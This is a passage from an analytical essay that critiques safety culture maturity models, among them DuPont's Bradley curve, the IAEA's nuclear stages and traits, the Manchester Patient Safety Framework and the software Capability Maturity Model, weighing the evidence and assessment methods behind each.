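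A more basic problem is how DuPont chose the best and worst sites for its 2008 benchmark. Charles Soczek, a DuPont consultant, wrote in *A Key Factor In Hazardous Processes* (2011) that the company had "calibrated" its four-stage model against performance. If DuPont picked the benchmark sites by their injury rates, it designed the score to separate sites with few injuries from sites with many, which would guarantee some correlation among those sites. The 2009 study used data going back to 1999, so it probably included many of the sites behind the benchmark. A proper test would apply the same score, unchanged, to new sites.

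Outsiders would struggle to run that test because the score is proprietary. DuPont designed the score, collected and analyzed the data, and sold the service. It also chose which sites and injury figures to include. Such research can be honest, but other researchers need to see how those choices affected the result. The CSB doesn't provide that check, and presents the correlation as DuPont's finding, with DuPont's chart.

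DuPont's data are some evidence for the curve, though weaker than the company implies. Robert Long, a critic of the safety industry who writes on the website SafetyRisk, goes too far when he claims that no research supports the curve. He also claims that research shows the opposite.

### Other explanations for the line

Low injury rates could raise scores on safety culture surveys. Workers who haven't seen an injury for two years have good reason to say that their managers care about safety. If a colleague lost a finger last month, the same workers may say the opposite, even though the managers haven't changed. Culture and injuries would then be correlated even if culture had no effect on injuries.

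The order of events can help separate these explanations. Payne (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, matched a 2007 survey of 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational company with records of process safety incidents from the year before and the year after. If past incidents affect answers, the survey should correlate with the earlier incidents. If climate affects incidents, the survey should also predict later incidents after controlling for earlier ones. dss+ advises clients to repeat its survey every two or three years, so it may already have the data for a much larger study of this kind on injuries.

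The type of work could also explain both the score and the injury rate. If ten engineering offices all scored about 75 with an injury rate near 0.5, and ten foundries scored about 45 with a rate near 5, a chart of all twenty would show the rate falling steeply as the score rose, even if the score had nothing to do with injuries within either group. A foundry that raised its score to 75 would still have the hazards of molten metal, so its injury rate might not fall. dss+ now sensibly compares each client with its own industry, but DuPont mentions no such adjustment in its summary of the 2009 study.

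In *The Science of Safety Culture*, the Construction Safety Research Alliance (CSRA) at the University of Colorado calls the curve's outcome measure, the total recordable injury rate, scientifically invalid. Small sites' rates do depend heavily on luck, but such random noise would normally weaken a correlation across 1,800 sites, so it can't be what produced the curve. Luck is a bigger problem for a single client trying to judge whether a program worked. CSRA does recommend some surveys, namely validated questionnaires on safety climate.

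### Injuries that nobody reports

Underreporting could produce the curve by itself. Suppose four plants, one at each stage, all have 8 injuries per 100 workers a year. If workers report all of them at the reactive plant, three quarters at the dependent one, half at the independent one and a quarter at the interdependent one, the recorded rates fall from 8 to 6, 4 and 2.

There is some reason to suspect this. DuPont tells its clients that the goal should always be zero. In a video that Danner played at the 2012 conference, staff at DuPont's James River plant in Virginia described zero as a choice that every employee makes every day. A worker there who reports a cut hand might feel they are admitting to a bad choice and spoiling the team's record.

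The United Steelworkers union accused DuPont of this problem in 2005. Its report, described in EHS Today's *United Steelworkers* (2005), claimed that the company's behavior-based safety program encouraged workers not to report injuries. A DuPont spokesperson, Leslie Beckhoff, replied that the union was using safety as a bargaining tactic, that its report contained many errors, and that it represented only about 1,800 of DuPont's 35,000 US employees. Both sides had a motive, since DuPont sells safety consulting, but that doesn't settle whether injuries went unreported. More recently the CSB, which had no stake in the dispute, found that the bonus scheme at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries and near misses.

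However, underreporting could also hide a real benefit of culture. If workers at reactive plants conceal injuries because they fear punishment, and workers at interdependent plants report everything, then injury rates fall more steeply across the stages than the records show. Comparing company records with an independent source, such as hospital or insurance records, would help show which effect is larger.

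### DuPont's reply about low rates

Danner anticipated a common objection by saying that injury rates can't determine an organization's stage, and that a company with low rates may still be reactive. So DuPont doesn't infer the stage from the injury rate alone, and a few reactive companies that have low rates by luck don't refute the curve.

If she is right that a company can have few injuries at any stage, the curve describes an average, and "predictably" overstates what a client can expect. She also said that a company may be able to cut injuries quickly but that changing its culture takes longer, which implies that something other than culture can lower the rate.

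Danner added that injury rates vary more at the reactive stage than at the interdependent one. Chance alone would produce some of that difference. If injuries are independent, random variation is about the square root of the expected number. A site with 200 workers and a rate of 8 has 16 expected injuries and a variation of about 4, or 2 points on the rate. At a rate of 0.5, it has 1 expected injury and a variation of only half a point. Rates should therefore be steadier at any site with few injuries, whatever its culture.

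### Who is responsible, and who finds out

The curve and Hudson's ladder both end in a workplace where everyone cares about safety, but they describe different ways of getting there. On the curve, responsibility shifts from managers to individual workers and then to teams. The ladder is mainly about information and trust, meaning whether bad news reaches someone who can act on it and whether workers feel safe passing it on.

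Suppose workers can reach a valve only by climbing onto a tank. At the dependent stage of the curve, they wear a harness because a supervisor orders them to. At the independent stage they wear it without an order, and at the interdependent stage they also remind anyone who forgets. A team could therefore reach the top of the curve while still having to climb onto the tank. On Hudson's ladder, it matters more whether somebody tells an engineer that the valve is in the wrong place, and whether the engineer moves it.

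The contrast is one of emphasis. DuPont's definition of its Excellence category includes a free exchange of information without fear of retribution, and Danner's example of an interdependent culture was a janitor pointing out a safety oversight to a grateful plant manager. But the curve's stages describe who looks after whom, so a company that follows them closely may put its effort into workers' behavior rather than into moving the valve.

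This emphasis suits personal safety better than process safety, because colleagues can watch each other's behavior but can't see inside a pipe. The survey covers only 12 of the 22 elements in DuPont's own safety management system, and leaves out the review of changes to equipment and processes. After the Texas City explosion, DuPont's consultants wrote 13 questions on process safety, but made them optional. Employees at the La Porte plant took the survey without any process safety questions in 2012, and the plant scored as World Class, two years before a toxic gas release there killed four workers.

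## The International Atomic Energy Agency's three stages of nuclear safety culture

The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) describes three stages by how people in an organization think and behave. The IAEA intended organizations to use the stages to work out where they were and where they wanted to be. The report gives no accident rate for any stage. A curve like DuPont's is of little use to nuclear operators, because reactor accidents are too rare to plot against a plant's culture.

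### From rules to goals to improvement

At stage I, an organization looks after safety because a government or regulator requires it to. Its managers regard safety as a technical matter and won't consider behavior or attitudes. At stage II, managers think safety performance is important even without pressure from a regulator. They set targets for it, as they do for the rest of the business, and try to meet them with technical fixes and procedures. At stage III, people believe that safety can always improve and that everyone can contribute.

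| | Stage I: rules | Stage II: goals | Stage III: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Managers blame people for not following the rules. | Managers add procedures and retraining. They blame people a little less. | Managers care more about what happened than about who did it, and they change the work process. |
| Conflict between departments | Departments compete, and nobody resolves their disputes. | Managers discourage conflict in the name of teamwork. | People admit that there is a conflict and look for a solution that suits both sides. |
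| Managers' role | They endorse the rules, push employees and expect results. | They apply management techniques, such as setting objectives. | They coach people to do better. |
| Short-term pressure | Short-term profit is all-important. | People must meet or beat short-term profit goals. They earn rewards for beating them, whatever happens later. | People study short-term results to find ways to improve long-term ones. |

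Stage II is less of an improvement than it sounds. Employees and managers still distrust each other, and people still think that safety costs money and reduces production. The change in how managers handle conflict could even be a step backwards. If the maintenance department thinks that operators are restarting a pump too soon, at stage I the two departments will quarrel, and somebody may notice the problem. At stage II, the maintenance staff may keep quiet to be good team players.

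The IAEA expects organizations at stage II to reach a plateau, as Shell did, and not to understand why more controls no longer improve results. They may then start to look at culture.

### How firmly the IAEA claims an order

The IAEA writes only that three stages "seem to emerge", and says an organization can show any combination of their characteristics at the same time. It says nobody can predict how long an organization will take to move through the stages. Experience suggested it would take a long time, though the IAEA hoped that plants would move faster once they could learn from each other. It advises plants to stay at each stage long enough for new practices to mature, and warns that too many initiatives at once can destabilize an organization.

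The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002) calls the three stages a simple and idealized picture. It says they are not distinct and that some parts of an organization may be ahead of others. Yet it also tells organizations that want to reach the third stage not to neglect "the importance of going through" the earlier ones, because good safety performance requires compliance with rules and high-quality engineering, which a plant must maintain even as it works on attitudes.

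Like Hudson's argument about systems, this shows only that a plant needs the first stage's engineering and procedures. The 1998 report also places blame, conflict between departments and the belief that safety is a nuisance in that stage, but a plant doesn't need those.

The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002), a training guide, offers another explanation for the order. It associates the first stage with the 1980s and earlier, when the industry relied on procedures, the second with the late 1980s and the 1990s, and the third with the late 1990s onwards. On this account, the stages partly reflect how the industry's ideas changed, so a plant that opens today doesn't have to repeat that history.

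The guide adds that people should not view a rule-based approach negatively, because some activities, such as emergency response, require strict compliance. This correction is sensible, but it makes the first stage harder to identify, since a plant at the third stage may be just as strict about its rules.

These qualifications make the model more believable but harder to test. If a plant can show any mixture of the stages, no mixture is evidence against the model. Testing the order would require following plants over many years to see which characteristics changed first. The 1998 report supports the sequence only by appealing to experience in general terms.

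The order also affects the advice plants receive. The 1998 report suggests that managers introduce root cause analysis (a search for the underlying reasons for an event) at stage II and use near-miss reporting as a cultural indicator at stage III. The IAEA says this advice is not universal, and elsewhere in the report it wants regulators to demand training in root cause analysis. Regulators are right to demand it, because a plant whose managers blame people for every mistake probably needs root cause analysis more than most plants do.

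### Choosing a stage by majority

The advisory group offered three questions to help an organization judge which stage it has reached. Does it achieve safety mainly through high engineering standards? Does it have clear safety goals and a comprehensive system for managing safety? Are most people, at all levels, actively and routinely involved in improving safety? The group thought that most nuclear organizations could answer the first two fairly positively, but that fewer could answer the third that way. If so, many plants were between the second and third stages, and the model would be of little use for distinguishing them.

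The training guide has a more formal method. An individual or group considers how the organization views mistakes, time, the role of managers, conflict and people, and picks the stage that best fits each view. The stage picked most often is the result.

Suppose a plant's managers chase short-term results and treat people as components of a system, which are both signs of the first stage. They also manage by objectives, a sign of the second, and they learn from mistakes and settle disputes well, both signs of the third. The five answers are then split 2–1–2 across the stages. For a tie like this, the IAEA tells assessors to draw an arrow linking the first and third stages. This reflects the answers better than averaging, which would put the plant at the second stage even though only one answer in five supports it.

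Ties may not be rare. With five factors and three stages there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sets of answers, and 90 of them tie, with two factors at each of two stages and one at the third. Real answers probably cluster at one stage more than this, since managers who blame people for mistakes are also likely to see them as components. But the IAEA expects people from different levels or departments to choose differently. A majority vote over five factors is also a crude composite measure, and the IAEA wrote in 1998 that no composite measure of safety culture existed or was likely to be found.

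### Signs of decline

Both 2002 publications describe how a good organization goes bad, in five stages:

| Stage of decline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Good results make people satisfied with themselves, and so can praise from outside evaluators. |
| Complacency | Minor events occur, and people examine them poorly. Managers delay or cancel some improvements. |
| Denial | Minor events multiply and more serious ones may follow, but managers treat each as an isolated case. They reject bad audit findings. |
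| Danger | Several potentially severe events occur. Managers and staff dismiss criticism as biased, and internal overseers are afraid to confront them. |
| Collapse | Everyone can see the problems. The regulator carries out special evaluations, the managers usually have to go, and recovery is very expensive. |

The advisory group wants organizations to recognize the decline during the first two stages, or early in the third at the latest. The first stage is the hardest to spot, because a safe plant also has good results and praise from outsiders. DuPont's La Porte plant received such praise when it scored as World Class. An assessor would have to know that the plant's confidence was unjustified, which may become clear only when events start to occur.

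A plant can decline through this sequence without moving back down the three stages. A plant in denial hasn't necessarily gone back to relying on rules, and it may still have safety targets, coaching and improvement teams. The decline starts with success, as in Hudson's account of reversion.

The IAEA also lists more concrete symptoms for inspectors and managers to watch for, including:

- a growing backlog of corrective actions, especially ones long past their deadlines
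- problems that keep coming back, which suggests that nobody found the real cause
- procedures that are past their review dates, so workers lose confidence in them and start to ignore them
- last-minute requests for exemptions from the rules before a reactor restarts
- heavy overtime that goes on for long periods
- a plant whose actual condition doesn't match its safety case
- more and more information that the company wants to keep commercially confidential.

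These symptoms are probably more useful to an inspector than the three stages. An inspector can count overdue repairs without having to judge what managers believe about human nature, and can repeat the count six months later.

The counts still need interpretation. A backlog may grow because employees have started to report more faults, which would be a good sign. The advisory group similarly warns regulators that they may hear of more failures as a plant becomes more open, and that overreacting could discourage that openness.

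### From stages to traits

American guidance instead described a healthy culture as a list of traits. *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*, from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, combined the industry's vocabulary with that of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, the NRC expects everyone who performs or oversees regulated nuclear work to foster traits such as a questioning attitude and a respectful work environment.

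In 2011 and 2012 the IAEA agreed with the NRC, other regulators and industry bodies to bring their models closer together. Organizations were struggling to comply with several sets of guidelines with similar aims but different structures. The existing guidance also focused on power plants, relied on Western ideas of safety culture and was hard to translate. The IAEA therefore held workshops in 2016 and 2017 with people from more countries and from medicine.

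The result was the IAEA's *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020), a working document, not an official publication. It has no stages and instead lists ten traits: individual responsibility, questioning attitude, communication, leader responsibility, decision-making, respectful work environment, continuous learning, problem identification and resolution, raising concerns, and work planning. The traits are divided into 43 attributes. Raising concerns, for example, includes having at least one confidential way to report a problem without going through line managers.

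The IAEA wanted a common vocabulary and did not present this as a rejection of stages. Organizations can agree on what a healthy culture looks like without agreeing on how one develops.

World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* reported that the traits would go into a revised management guide and the IAEA's independent safety culture assessments. The IAEA expected to finish the guide by the end of 2020, but editors were still working on the draft in August 2025. That draft, the IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025), has an appendix of traits and attributes, but no section heading mentions stages. A Swiss bookseller dates the finished guide to May 2026. In the IAEA's recent guidance, then, traits have the central place that stages had around 2000.

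The stages are still in use in Canada. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *REGDOC-2.1.2, Safety Culture* adapts them from the three older IAEA and advisory group publications and renames them "requirement-driven", "goal-driven" and "continually improving". The commission requires nuclear power plants to assess their safety culture at least every five years, and advises them to relate their assessments to five characteristics of a healthy culture. It recommends, but doesn't require, using the stages to set a baseline and track changes. It also says organizations and teams may "fluctuate" between stages, which largely contradicts the claim that they move up through the stages in order.

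Canadian plants can assess their own safety culture, hire outsiders or use a mixed team. The commission notes that self-assessment is less objective but that the organization learns more from it. It wants assessors to combine methods such as surveys, interviews and observation, and to try to understand the culture rather than only check it against a list.

### What a regulator gains and loses

Suppose an inspector learns that contractors have stopped using a plant's confidential reporting line because two who used it lost their next contracts. An inspector who assesses safety culture by traits can record this as a weakness in raising concerns and ask the plant to correct it. If the inspector is judging the plant's stage instead, this is one piece of evidence among many, and the plant might well keep its stage. A regulator that uses traits also doesn't have to assume that plants develop in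 a set order, so it can expect root cause analysis and near-miss reporting from every plant at once.

The traits in the harmonized model describe only a healthy culture. The model describes leaders who are often present in the workplace, but not what a mediocre organization does instead, so assessors have to judge for themselves how far a plant falls short. The IAEA's 1991 definition had the same drawback, which staged models were meant to remedy. Without descriptions of the lower grades, two inspectors could agree that a plant plans work poorly but disagree about whether it has improved since the last visit.

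A plant that is weak on most of the 43 attributes also can't tell from the list where to begin. The three stages suggest a starting point, even if there is little evidence for their order. The ten traits may not be distinct, either. If employees answer every question according to how much they trust their managers, ten ratings would contain little more information than one.

The IAEA says its harmonized model is not a checklist, but a regulator that rated plants on it would struggle to keep managers from treating it as one. Managers would learn which attributes inspectors ask about and prepare evidence for each. Rating plants by stage also tempts managers to prepare in this way, but a list of attributes makes it easier.

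Using both traits and stages, as Canada does, could make up for some of these losses. Assessors could use the traits to decide what to examine and the stages to describe how far a plant has come. However, the commission wrote its detailed stage descriptors for 14 indicators, such as planning, feedback and training, which don't correspond to its five characteristics, and it offers them mainly as information for smaller licensees. A power plant operator that wants to know what clear accountability for safety looks like at the first or second stage would have to write most of the description itself.

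## The Manchester Patient Safety Framework and the case for stages as an aid to discussion

The Manchester Patient Safety Framework is a grid that healthcare teams use to rate and discuss their own safety culture. Researchers at the University of Manchester developed it for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in the early 2000s, starting from the five-stage ladder that Dianne Parker and Hudson had made for Shell. The Manchester researchers told users not to assess anyone's performance with it. It is therefore the clearest example of a more modest case for ladders, that a ladder helps people talk about safety whether or not it measures safety.

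### From Shell to the doctor's surgery

The first version was for general practices and primary care trusts, the local bodies that then ran much NHS care outside hospitals. For *Patient safety culture in primary care*, Kirk, Parker and colleagues (2007) reviewed the literature and surveyed experts by post to find the dimensions, then interviewed 30 clinicians and managers about what each dimension would look like at the five stages. They tested the result in 33 more interviews and 14 focus groups, where participants found it sensible and useful. As with Shell's descriptors, the researchers supplied the stages.

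That version had nine dimensions. Another team produced a version for community pharmacies after ten focus groups with 67 pharmacists and support staff. Marshall, Cruickshank and colleagues adapted the grid again in *Assessing the safety culture of care homes* (2017). EURIPA, a European association of rural doctors, has a version for rural practices.

The hospital version is the *Manchester Patient Safety Framework* (Parker, Kirk and colleagues, 2006). Its ten dimensions are continuous improvement, the priority given to safety, responsibility for errors, recording incidents, evaluating incidents, learning from them, communication, personnel management, training, and team working. The stages run from A to E, and the middle one has Westrum's old name, "bureaucratic". Here is the row on recording incidents, condensed:

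| Stage | Recording incidents |
|---|---|
| A. Pathological | Reporting is haphazard. Managers stay in "blissful ignorance" until something serious happens or a solicitor writes. They punish individuals. |
| B. Reactive | A basic reporting system exists, but nobody encourages staff to use it or analyzes the data. Staff fear blame. |
| C. Bureaucratic | A central, anonymous system involves a lot of form-filling. Managers ask for reports, including near misses, but staff don't feel safe making them. |
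| D. Proactive | Reporting is easy, and staff feel safe doing it. Managers look for trends and treat reports as a chance to learn. |
| E. Generative | Reporting is second nature because staff trust the investigations. The hospital actively encourages patients to report too. |

Each cell contains several statements, and a hospital may match some but not others. For example, it might have a central system with far too many forms that its staff nevertheless trust. Someone who has to tick one box must ignore either the forms or the trust, whereas a team can discuss both.

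### A workshop, step by step

The framework's instructions describe a team exercise:

1. Each person reads the descriptors alone and ticks the one that fits best on each dimension, marking T for the team or O for the whole organization. Anyone torn between two cells can tick both.
2. People compare their ratings.
3. They take the dimensions in turn, discuss why their ratings differ and see whether they can agree.
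4. They look at the whole profile, find the weak dimensions and read what more mature organizations do.
5. They decide what to change.

Facilitators vary the second step. *A comparative assessment of two tools designed to support patient safety culture* (Litchfield, Marsden and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for general practices in which people rate the practice in pairs before the group discussion. Phipps, Jones and colleagues (2018) ran pharmacy workshops, described in *Organizational conditions for engagement in quality and safety improvement*, in which the facilitators collected everyone's ratings and presented an anonymous summary. They had also replaced the stage names with the numbers 1 to 5, because a pilot test suggested that the names could bias people's answers. That seems wise, since few people would willingly call their workplace "pathological" in front of their manager.

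Suppose a practice's three doctors put incident recording at stage D and its two receptionists put it at B. The doctors report mistakes freely, but the receptionists stopped after a doctor scolded one of them over a lost test result. If a survey scored the stages from 1 to 5 and averaged the answers, the practice would get 3.2, which is closest to stage C, the bureaucratic stage. Nobody in the practice chose that stage, and the practice may not have the central reporting system that its description includes.

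In a workshop, each rating comes from someone who sees a different part of the practice, so the team can use differences between ratings to decide where to look. In this case, that would lead them to the lost test result. Survey designers usually treat such differences as error, because they assume that a workplace has one true score and that each answer is an imperfect reading of it. Their remedy is to collect more answers.

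Some disagreement is only about wording, though. A staff member in Litchfield and colleagues' study said that her group had marked itself down because it did things differently from the way the text described, even though its own way suited the practice better. A facilitator can resolve this by asking people why they chose a cell, which someone analyzing a survey usually can't do.

### Why the rating might not need to be accurate

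If a practice scores low on a questionnaire item about whether it encourages all its staff to report incidents, managers learn that something is wrong but not what a better practice would do. The next cell on the grid describes what a better practice does. A team that reads it may realize for the first time that people elsewhere report near misses without fear, and ask why they can't. If they find the reason and fix it, it hardly matters that they rated themselves C when an expert would have said B.

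Goncalves Filho and Waterson make a related argument using a distinction that the ergonomist John Wilson borrowed in 1987 from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Wilson called formal attitude questionnaires "hot" because they are full of data but require little participation, and informal discussions "cool" because participants have to supply much of the content themselves. Supplying the content can also make participants feel that they own the conclusions. Goncalves Filho and Waterson suggest that maturity models are cool and that, for people who manage safety, the process may matter more than the result. They would like organizations to combine such models with other methods.

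I think this is the most defensible use of a ladder, and it requires much less than Hudson's or DuPont's.

 A team can learn from the grid without believing that organizations climb it in order, or that anyone could place them on it precisely.

But the descriptors still have to be right, because people who use the grid learn from them. They record what clinicians and managers thought good practice looked like, and some are debatable. According to the top cell for continuous improvement, for example, protocols become less necessary over time because good practice has become second nature. A surgical team that acted on this might drop a checklist that catches a rare but fatal mistake.

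The conversation may also not need a ladder. A team could spend the same two hours discussing its last five incidents with the same facilitator, and might come away with a better list of things to fix. The studies of the framework described below did not compare the two approaches.

### What happened when teams used it

Phipps and colleagues followed ten community pharmacies in north-west England, with 50 staff between them, for up to a year. They held workshops at the start, after six months and after twelve, with visits and focus groups in between. Some pharmacies made changes. One put up a whiteboard to improve communication in the dispensary, and staff later said it had helped. Another moved some of its work to a second, quieter dispensary.

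About half the pharmacies made little progress. At two, staff thought their problems came from a lack of resources, which only head office could solve. At another, the pharmacist stayed at the counter during the first workshop and called to the staff to hurry up. Workload was a barrier almost everywhere, but according to Litchfield and colleagues, the general practice version of the grid has no dimension for it.

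The discussion works best where people already trust each other, so the teams that most need it may benefit least. At one pharmacy, some staff said little in the first workshop because they expected certain colleagues in the room to react badly, perhaps even to punish them. Private ratings and anonymous summaries help, but someone still has to explain the low ratings to the group.

Two randomized trials provide stronger evidence. In the Netherlands, researchers assigned 30 general practices to three groups. One group filled in a safety culture questionnaire, another did so and then had a workshop of three and a half hours, and the third did neither. The workshop included teaching on patient safety and used a Dutch translation of the Manchester grid to discuss each practice's two weakest areas. The researchers counted the incidents that practices reported:

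| Group | Reports in the year before | Reports in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18 | 4 |
| Questionnaire only | 15 | 82 |
| Questionnaire and workshop | 70 | 224 |

After adjusting for the starting numbers and other differences, the researchers estimated that workshop practices reported 42 times as many incidents as control practices, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 10 to 178. The ratio is this large partly because the control group's reports fell to four. The workshop group's own total roughly tripled. The evidence for the questionnaire alone is weak, because 57 of that group's 82 reports came from one practice, where an employee had attended a separate workshop on incident reporting.

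A year later, staff in the three groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their safety culture. Either the workshop changed what people did without changing their opinion of the practice, or the trial was too small to detect a change in opinion. The trial also can't separate the effect of the grid from that of the teaching.

The German trial was larger, with 60 general practices, and used a similar matrix in three team sessions over nine months. The teams chose about ten improvements per practice. After a year, practices that had used the matrix did not differ significantly from the control group in how they managed errors, the main outcome, or in 11 other indicators and the safety climate. They reported more incidents, an average of 4.85 against 3.10, and wrote better reports. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, and with so many outcomes one or two might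 do so by chance. But the Dutch result was in the same direction, so the effect on reporting is probably real.

None of these studies measured harm to patients. More reports are a good sign if staff used to hide their mistakes, but a practice can report three times as many incidents and still injure as many patients. One pharmacist in Phipps and colleagues' study noticed fewer errors in a new early-morning session, when the phones were quieter, but nobody had analyzed the error reports in detail.

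Measuring errors directly may be feasible. Phipps and colleagues cite estimates that British pharmacies catch dispensing errors in about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of items before they reach the patient. A pharmacy that dispenses 5,000 items a month would catch 10 to 20 errors a month. Researchers could check a sample of items themselves before and after the workshops, so that the result wouldn't depend on how willing staff were to report errors.

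### When the discussion becomes a score

The framework's instructions rule out using it for "performance management or assessment purposes", or to blame a team whose culture is not mature enough. But they also recommend it for evaluating attempts to change a team's culture, which means comparing ratings from before and after. That treats the ratings as a measure, so the developers left open the possibility of the use they warned against. The Royal College of Nursing's *Safety culture* page lists the framework among "survey tools".

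In Canada, where accreditation requires hospitals to measure safety culture, Law, Zimmerman and colleagues turned the framework into a survey. For *Assessment of Safety Culture Maturity in a Hospital Setting* (2010), they gave 360 copies of a 24-question version to staff in four programs at Hamilton Health Sciences, an Ontario hospital organization. For each question, staff chose one of five statements listed in scrambled order. The researchers got 163 replies, 63 percent of them from nurses and only 2.5 percent, or about four, from doctors.

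The stage for each dimension was the highest one that at least 66 percent of the answers reached or exceeded. Three dimensions came out as proactive, six as bureaucratic, and personnel management as reactive. Hospital leaders found the summaries helpful for choosing what to improve. The study has no figures on harm to patients.

The dimension on recording incidents fell 0.16 percentage points short of the proactive stage. It had at most three questions, so 163 people gave at most 489 answers, and each answer counted for at least 0.2 percentage points. One different answer would have moved the organization up a stage on this dimension. Teamwork reached the proactive stage, although about one answer in six described it as pathological or reactive. Those answers would have been a natural starting point for a workshop. Law and colleagues recognize that their combined results could hide large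 differences between programs and professions, and they recommend analyzing each group separately.

Ranking such scores can make them less accurate. Goncalves Filho and Waterson warn that benchmarking can serve hidden agendas and lead to gaming, and they mention the misuse of safety culture in league tables. Suppose a hospital board compares how two wards rate themselves on recording incidents. One chooses B after an honest argument, and the other ticks D with little discussion. If the board praises the second ward, the first will have a reason to tick D next year without the argument. If it does, the board will lose both the discussion and an accurate rating.

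Defenders of the framework can reply that this is a reason to keep the ratings inside the team. Facilitators can promise this at the start. *Infection prevention control and organisational patient safety culture* describes a plan to do so at two hospitals, where researchers would tell staff that the workshop was for self-reflection. The board could ask each ward what it decided to change and whether it did, and use a separate anonymous survey if it needs to compare wards.

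That is good advice, but a board with money to help one ward will still want to see any ratings that exist, to decide which ward needs it most. Wards can also choose easy changes just to have something to show. Still, a board can check whether a whiteboard is on the wall more easily than whether a ward is proactive.

### After 2012

The National Patient Safety Agency, the NHS body that had endorsed the framework, promoted it until the agency closed in 2012. Since then, the framework has been used in pharmacy workshops and adapted for care homes, though no national body has encouraged its use. The University of Manchester's Centre for Pharmacoepidemiology and Drug Safety offers the pharmacy version for download in *Research tools*.

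The Royal College of General Practitioners also included the framework in its patient safety toolkit, alongside an anonymous 30-question online survey. Litchfield and colleagues asked staff at English general practices about both. Staff liked hearing from colleagues in other roles during the framework workshop, and one valued having an outsider who could give quieter staff permission to speak. But another called the grid "far too wordy", and a third thought it still felt like a Shell document. The survey took ten minutes, and all nine practices in the study completed it. The workshop took one to two hours, and five practices could not find time for it.

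## Capability maturity models, from software engineering to responsible AI governance

The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) places software organizations on five levels according to how they manage their projects. Its appraisers look for plans, reviews and records, whereas users of a safety culture ladder look for trust and attitudes. Companies and researchers have since applied the same design to AI governance.

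*Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) dates work on the model to 1986, when the US government asked the Software Engineering Institute for a way to assess its software contractors. Curtis, in *A Mature View of the CMM*, denies that the model began as a test for bidders. He traces it to Watts Humphrey, who had studied what separated successful from unsuccessful projects at IBM before joining the institute in 1986. Customers were soon using the model to choose contractors, and companies were using it to improve themselves.

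### The five levels

Each level above the first has its own "key process areas", groups of related activities that the organization must carry out. There are 18 in all.

| Level | How the organization works | Process areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | People improvise, and success depends on who happens to be on the project. | None |
| 2. Repeatable | Managers track cost, schedule and functions on each project, so they can repeat an earlier success on a similar one. | Six, including project planning and configuration management (control over versions of the software) |
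| 3. Defined | Every project uses a tailored version of one documented standard process. | Seven, including training and peer reviews |
| 4. Managed | The organization measures its processes and products and keeps them within numerical limits. | Two, both on measurement and quality goals |
| 5. Optimizing | It uses the measurements to prevent defects and to test new methods. | Three, including defect prevention |

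In 1993 very few organizations had reached the top two levels, so the model's developers defined those levels largely by analogy with other industries. Paulk and colleagues expected that as an organization moved up the levels, its projects would finish closer to target, with less variation between them, and that costs and development time would fall. They thought moving from level 1 to level 2 could take several years, and each later move about two years.

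### How an appraisal assigns a level

An appraisal has six steps:

1. The organizers choose a team of experienced software professionals and train them in the model.
2. People from the site fill in a questionnaire.
3. The team goes through the answers and picks out areas to investigate.
4. The team visits the site, interviews staff and reads documents.
5. It lists the strengths and weaknesses it has found.
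6. It draws up a profile of the process areas whose goals the site has and has not met.

To reach a level, an organization must satisfy every process area at that level and below, which means meeting all of each area's goals. Suppose a company satisfies 17 of the 18 areas but fails configuration management because it can't reliably say which version of its code it has shipped. Configuration management belongs to level 2, so the company is at level 1, the same level as a company that satisfies no areas.

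This rule stops a company from making up for a serious gap by doing well elsewhere, but it also makes the level a poor summary of a company with a single problem, which the profile would show at once. Curtis says the institute trained its evaluators to compare bidders by their profiles and not to score levels.

Two appraisals of the same company can also produce different results. One team may examine a whole division and the other a single product line, and they may sample different projects. Paulk and colleagues warn against comparing results without knowing what each team examined.

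### Why the lower levels must come first

According to the CMM, a company should complete the levels in order because deadline pressure can undo practices introduced too early. A company at level 1 routinely accepts deadlines it can't meet. If it introduces peer reviews, in which programmers check each other's work, it will drop them as soon as a project falls behind. At level 2, managers learn to make commitments they can keep, which protects the reviews introduced at level 3.

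Measurement comes after standardization because a company without a standard process will collect figures that mean something different on each project. The company then needs stable results before it experiments with new methods, because otherwise it can't tell an improvement from ordinary variation.

This is a better argument than Hudson's for the culture ladder because it specifies what will go wrong at each step if a company skips the one before. Researchers could also test it, for example by checking whether level 2 companies keep doing peer reviews under tight deadlines more often than level 1 companies do. Paulk and colleagues support it with experience from appraisals but give no figures.

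They also make large exceptions. A level 1 company may benefit from peer reviews, which belong to level 3, or from trying out new technology, which belongs to level 5. They often advise level 1 companies to set up a process improvement group, another level 3 feature. So a company must claim the levels in order, but it has much more freedom in the order in which it adopts the practices. Curtis says experienced consultants introduce peer reviews as soon as they think the company can protect them, whatever its level.

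### What the CMM leaves out

Appraisers using the CMM check whether a company estimates the size of its software by a documented procedure. Two appraisers are more likely to agree on this than on whether workers feel safe reporting a mistake, which a culture ladder might cover, because they can read the procedure and check whether recent projects followed it.

The appraisers are supposed to look beyond the paperwork, so a procedure that nobody uses should fail. For each process area, the model lists practices under five headings: the organization's commitment, its resources and training, the work itself, measurement, and checks that people follow the process.

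The CMM mostly leaves out hiring, keeping and motivating good people. It also mostly leaves out the "people issues" of changing a culture, which Paulk and colleagues say an improvement program will need to deal with. Curtis nevertheless thinks culture changes as a company moves up the model's levels. At level 1, managers look for someone to blame when a project is late. At level 2, staff help set the deadline, and managers blame the process if they miss it. Hudson's ladder describes a similar shift, but on the CMM new procedures come first and new attitudes are expected to follow.

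Mark Fleming adapted the five levels of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) to safety culture. He kept the idea of progressing through the levels in order but replaced the process areas with dimensions such as trust and communication. Appraisers can't check those dimensions against a procedure, so his model lacks what made CMM ratings checkable.

### Did higher levels bring better software?

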